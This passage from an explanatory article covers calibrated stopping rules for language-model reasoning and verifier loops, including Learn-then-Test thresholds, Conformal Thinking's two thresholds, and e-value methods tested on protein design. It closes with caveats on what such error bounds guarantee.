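A stopping rule can limit an error that is defined without reference to correct answers. *Thought calibration* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) also uses Learn-then-Test to set thresholds, for classifiers that take a model's internal activations as input. One classifier predicts whether the current answer is right. Another, like Learn-to-Stop, predicts whether the current answer matches the model's final answer, so it can be calibrated without an answer key.

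On 50 held-out questions from a set of 1,000 hard mathematics and science problems, Wu and colleagues' method used up to 60% fewer reasoning tokens with no loss of accuracy. On three other benchmarks it saved up to 20%. The classifier for correctness was overconfident, which they attribute to problems that the model can't solve at any length. The classifier for matching answers generally kept to its error targets, even on the new benchmarks, where the theory no longer applied. Its calibration problems were hard, so the new benchmarks may have needed no more reasoning than those problems did, which would make the change of tasks a safer one.

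Stopping rules based on activations aren't always better. When Dong and colleagues tried a simple activation-based classifier on Qwen3-8B, it saved about as much as a static budget on MATH-500 and much less on MMLU-Pro. A more powerful classifier might do better.

A rule that stops only when the model's confidence passes a threshold wastes tokens on questions the model can't solve, because its confidence may never get that high. *Conformal Thinking* adds a lower threshold, so reasoning ends in success if confidence passes the upper one and in failure if it falls below the lower one. The lower threshold rises as the model uses tokens, so the model has to keep gaining confidence to continue.

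A confident stop is an error if the answer is wrong. The loss from giving up is the fraction of remaining checkpoints, counting the current one, at which the model's answer would have been right, so three out of ten gives a loss of 0.3. Wang and colleagues set a separate limit on each type of error and add a safety margin to the error measured on the calibration set, with a larger margin for a smaller set. In 40 trials on past AIME problems, each with 50 calibration questions, thresholds chosen without the margin often exceeded the limits. With the margin, the error rates stayed below their targets.

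Giving up saves the most tokens when many questions are beyond the model. Wang and colleagues mixed questions that Qwen3-8B could and couldn't solve within its full budget. When three quarters were solvable, the upper threshold alone produced most of the savings. When half or fewer were solvable, many chains ran to the token limit without becoming confident, and adding the second threshold gave similar accuracy with fewer tokens.

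Their guarantee assumes that the error rate moves in only one direction as a threshold changes, an assumption Learn-then-Test doesn't need. They also choose the lower threshold after the upper one. This could in theory break the first limit, though they expect that only after an extreme change in the questions. The limit on giving up was harder to keep when the new chains were longer than those in the calibration set. Dong and colleagues also saw most of their failures with a shift toward longer chains.

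*Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) separates the decision to stop from the decision to answer. The model reasons within a fixed token limit, and a calibrated rule then uses the probabilities of the words in its answer to decide whether to return it. The rule limits the average rate at which the system returns wrong answers.

### Loops that stop when a verifier accepts

When a generator learns from a verifier's feedback, false acceptances can build up over a run, so Hegazy and colleagues calibrate on complete runs instead of single answers. Their method needs a log of past runs of the same loop, with the verifier's score and an oracle's label for each round's proposal. Proposals within a run can depend on each other in any way, but the runs must be independent and the new run must come from the same source as the logged ones.

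In each round of a new run, the method measures the evidence that the proposal is correct. It collects the wrong proposals from the same round of the past runs and adds the new one to the group. Each member gets a weight according to how much more typical its recent scores are of correct proposals than of wrong ones. The result is an e-value:

e-value = number in the group × weight of the new proposal ÷ total weight of the group

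Suppose the log has 99 wrong proposals from this round with a combined weight of 60, and the new proposal has a weight of 40. Its e-value is the number of proposals times its share of the total weight, or 100 × 40/100 = 40. If the new proposal is also wrong, nothing systematic distinguishes it from the other 99, so on average it gets a hundredth of the total weight and its e-value averages at most 1. A quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 has at most a 1 in 300 chance of reaching 300, so a large e-value is strong evidence that the proposal is correct.

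The comparison accounts for the generator's adaptation. If wrong proposals tend to get high scores by round 20, the logged wrong proposals from that round will have high scores too, so a new high score will be only weak evidence that a proposal is correct.

The method then divides an error budget among the rounds. With a 10% limit and 30 rounds, equal shares allow each round a 1 in 300 chance of a false acceptance, so a single proposal needs an e-value of at least 300. The 30 chances add up to at most 10%, however the rounds depend on each other. If the loop is collecting several proposals, each can pass with a lower e-value when others also have strong evidence. For example, two proposals can pass with e-values of 150 each.

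These requirements can be far too strict, because an e-value can't exceed the number of proposals in the group. With 99 wrong proposals in the log, a new one can score at most 100, so it can't reach 300. Hegazy and colleagues therefore use a second set of labelled runs to find how far they can loosen the requirements. They replay the stopping rule on these runs at several settings and calculate the share of accepted proposals that were wrong.

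That share doesn't always rise as the rule gets looser, since a looser rule may accept a correct proposal before it reaches a wrong one. Standard calibration can fail in such cases. The solution is to use a setting only if it would pass the calculation whatever happened in the new run. This keeps the expected share of wrong proposals among those accepted below the limit. If the loop stops with one proposal, this expected share is the chance of a false acceptance. Unlike the Learn-then-Test guarantee, this one is an average over possible logs as well as new runs, and it has no separate confidence level.

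Over 50 rounds of an artificial test, the verifier gradually shifted its rewards from the right region to a neighbouring wrong one, which made its high scores less reliable. The share of wrong acceptances averaged 8.2%, below the 10% limit.

The protein-design test is closer to a real search. In each of 30 rounds, a generator produced eight protein structures, four of them developed from the previous round's best. Another model generated amino-acid sequences that might fold into each structure, and the fast predictor ESMFold scored how well they would fold into it. The best design of the round became the proposal, and AlphaFold 3 later labelled it correct or wrong. Hegazy and colleagues recorded 300 runs for each of two generators, RFdiffusion and Proteina. They tested the stopping rule on each run in turn, using 199 of the others to calculate e-values and the remaining 100 to adjust the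 requirements.

As Hegazy and colleagues raised the limit from 5% to 20%, the loop returned more designs and a larger share of them were wrong. Asking for five or ten designs instead of one changed the error rate very little. An operator could therefore use the limit as an adjustable control, at least under favourable conditions. All 300 runs came from ten design tasks with different lengths for parts of the protein, so each new run closely resembled many in the log. The labels also required 9,000 AlphaFold 3 predictions for each generator. A team that changed its generator or verifier would probably need a new log, and Hegazy and colleagues list the need for future runs to resemble past ones as a limitation.

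### An error rate is not a verdict on one answer

These bounds count cases in which the system doesn't commit to an answer, so the error rate among the answers it does commit to can exceed the limit. In the loop, a run that accepts nothing has no false acceptances. If half of the runs accept nothing, a 10% limit allows 20% of the accepted proposals to be wrong. Similarly, the limit on wrong confident stops in *Conformal Thinking* is a share of all questions. If the model stops confidently on only a fifth of them, a 5% limit allows a quarter of those confident answers to be wrong.

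A rule can also meet its target on average but do badly on one group of questions. Suppose 90% of a service's questions are easy, and early exit loses 1% of the easy questions and 41% of the hard ones. The overall loss is 5%, so the rule meets its target, but someone who asks only hard questions loses about two in five. An operator who can identify the hard questions beforehand could calibrate on them separately, but this would take more labelled questions.

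The bounds can also hold when the model is usually wrong. Under Dong and colleagues' definition, a rule that answers immediately has zero risk on a task the model always fails. *Conformal Thinking* limits confident wrong answers, which is closer to what a user cares about.

When a certified rule lets the model continue, this is not evidence that more reasoning will help. The calibration set may simply have been too small to justify a looser threshold, or the signal may be poor.

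A certified rule could still stop the ages problem at 128 tokens and return 99, because its target allows a few such losses. Dong and colleagues point out that a lost answer looks the same as any other, and they recommend keeping full reasoning available where a wrong answer would have serious consequences. Full reasoning removes the risk from stopping early, but its answer can still be wrong.
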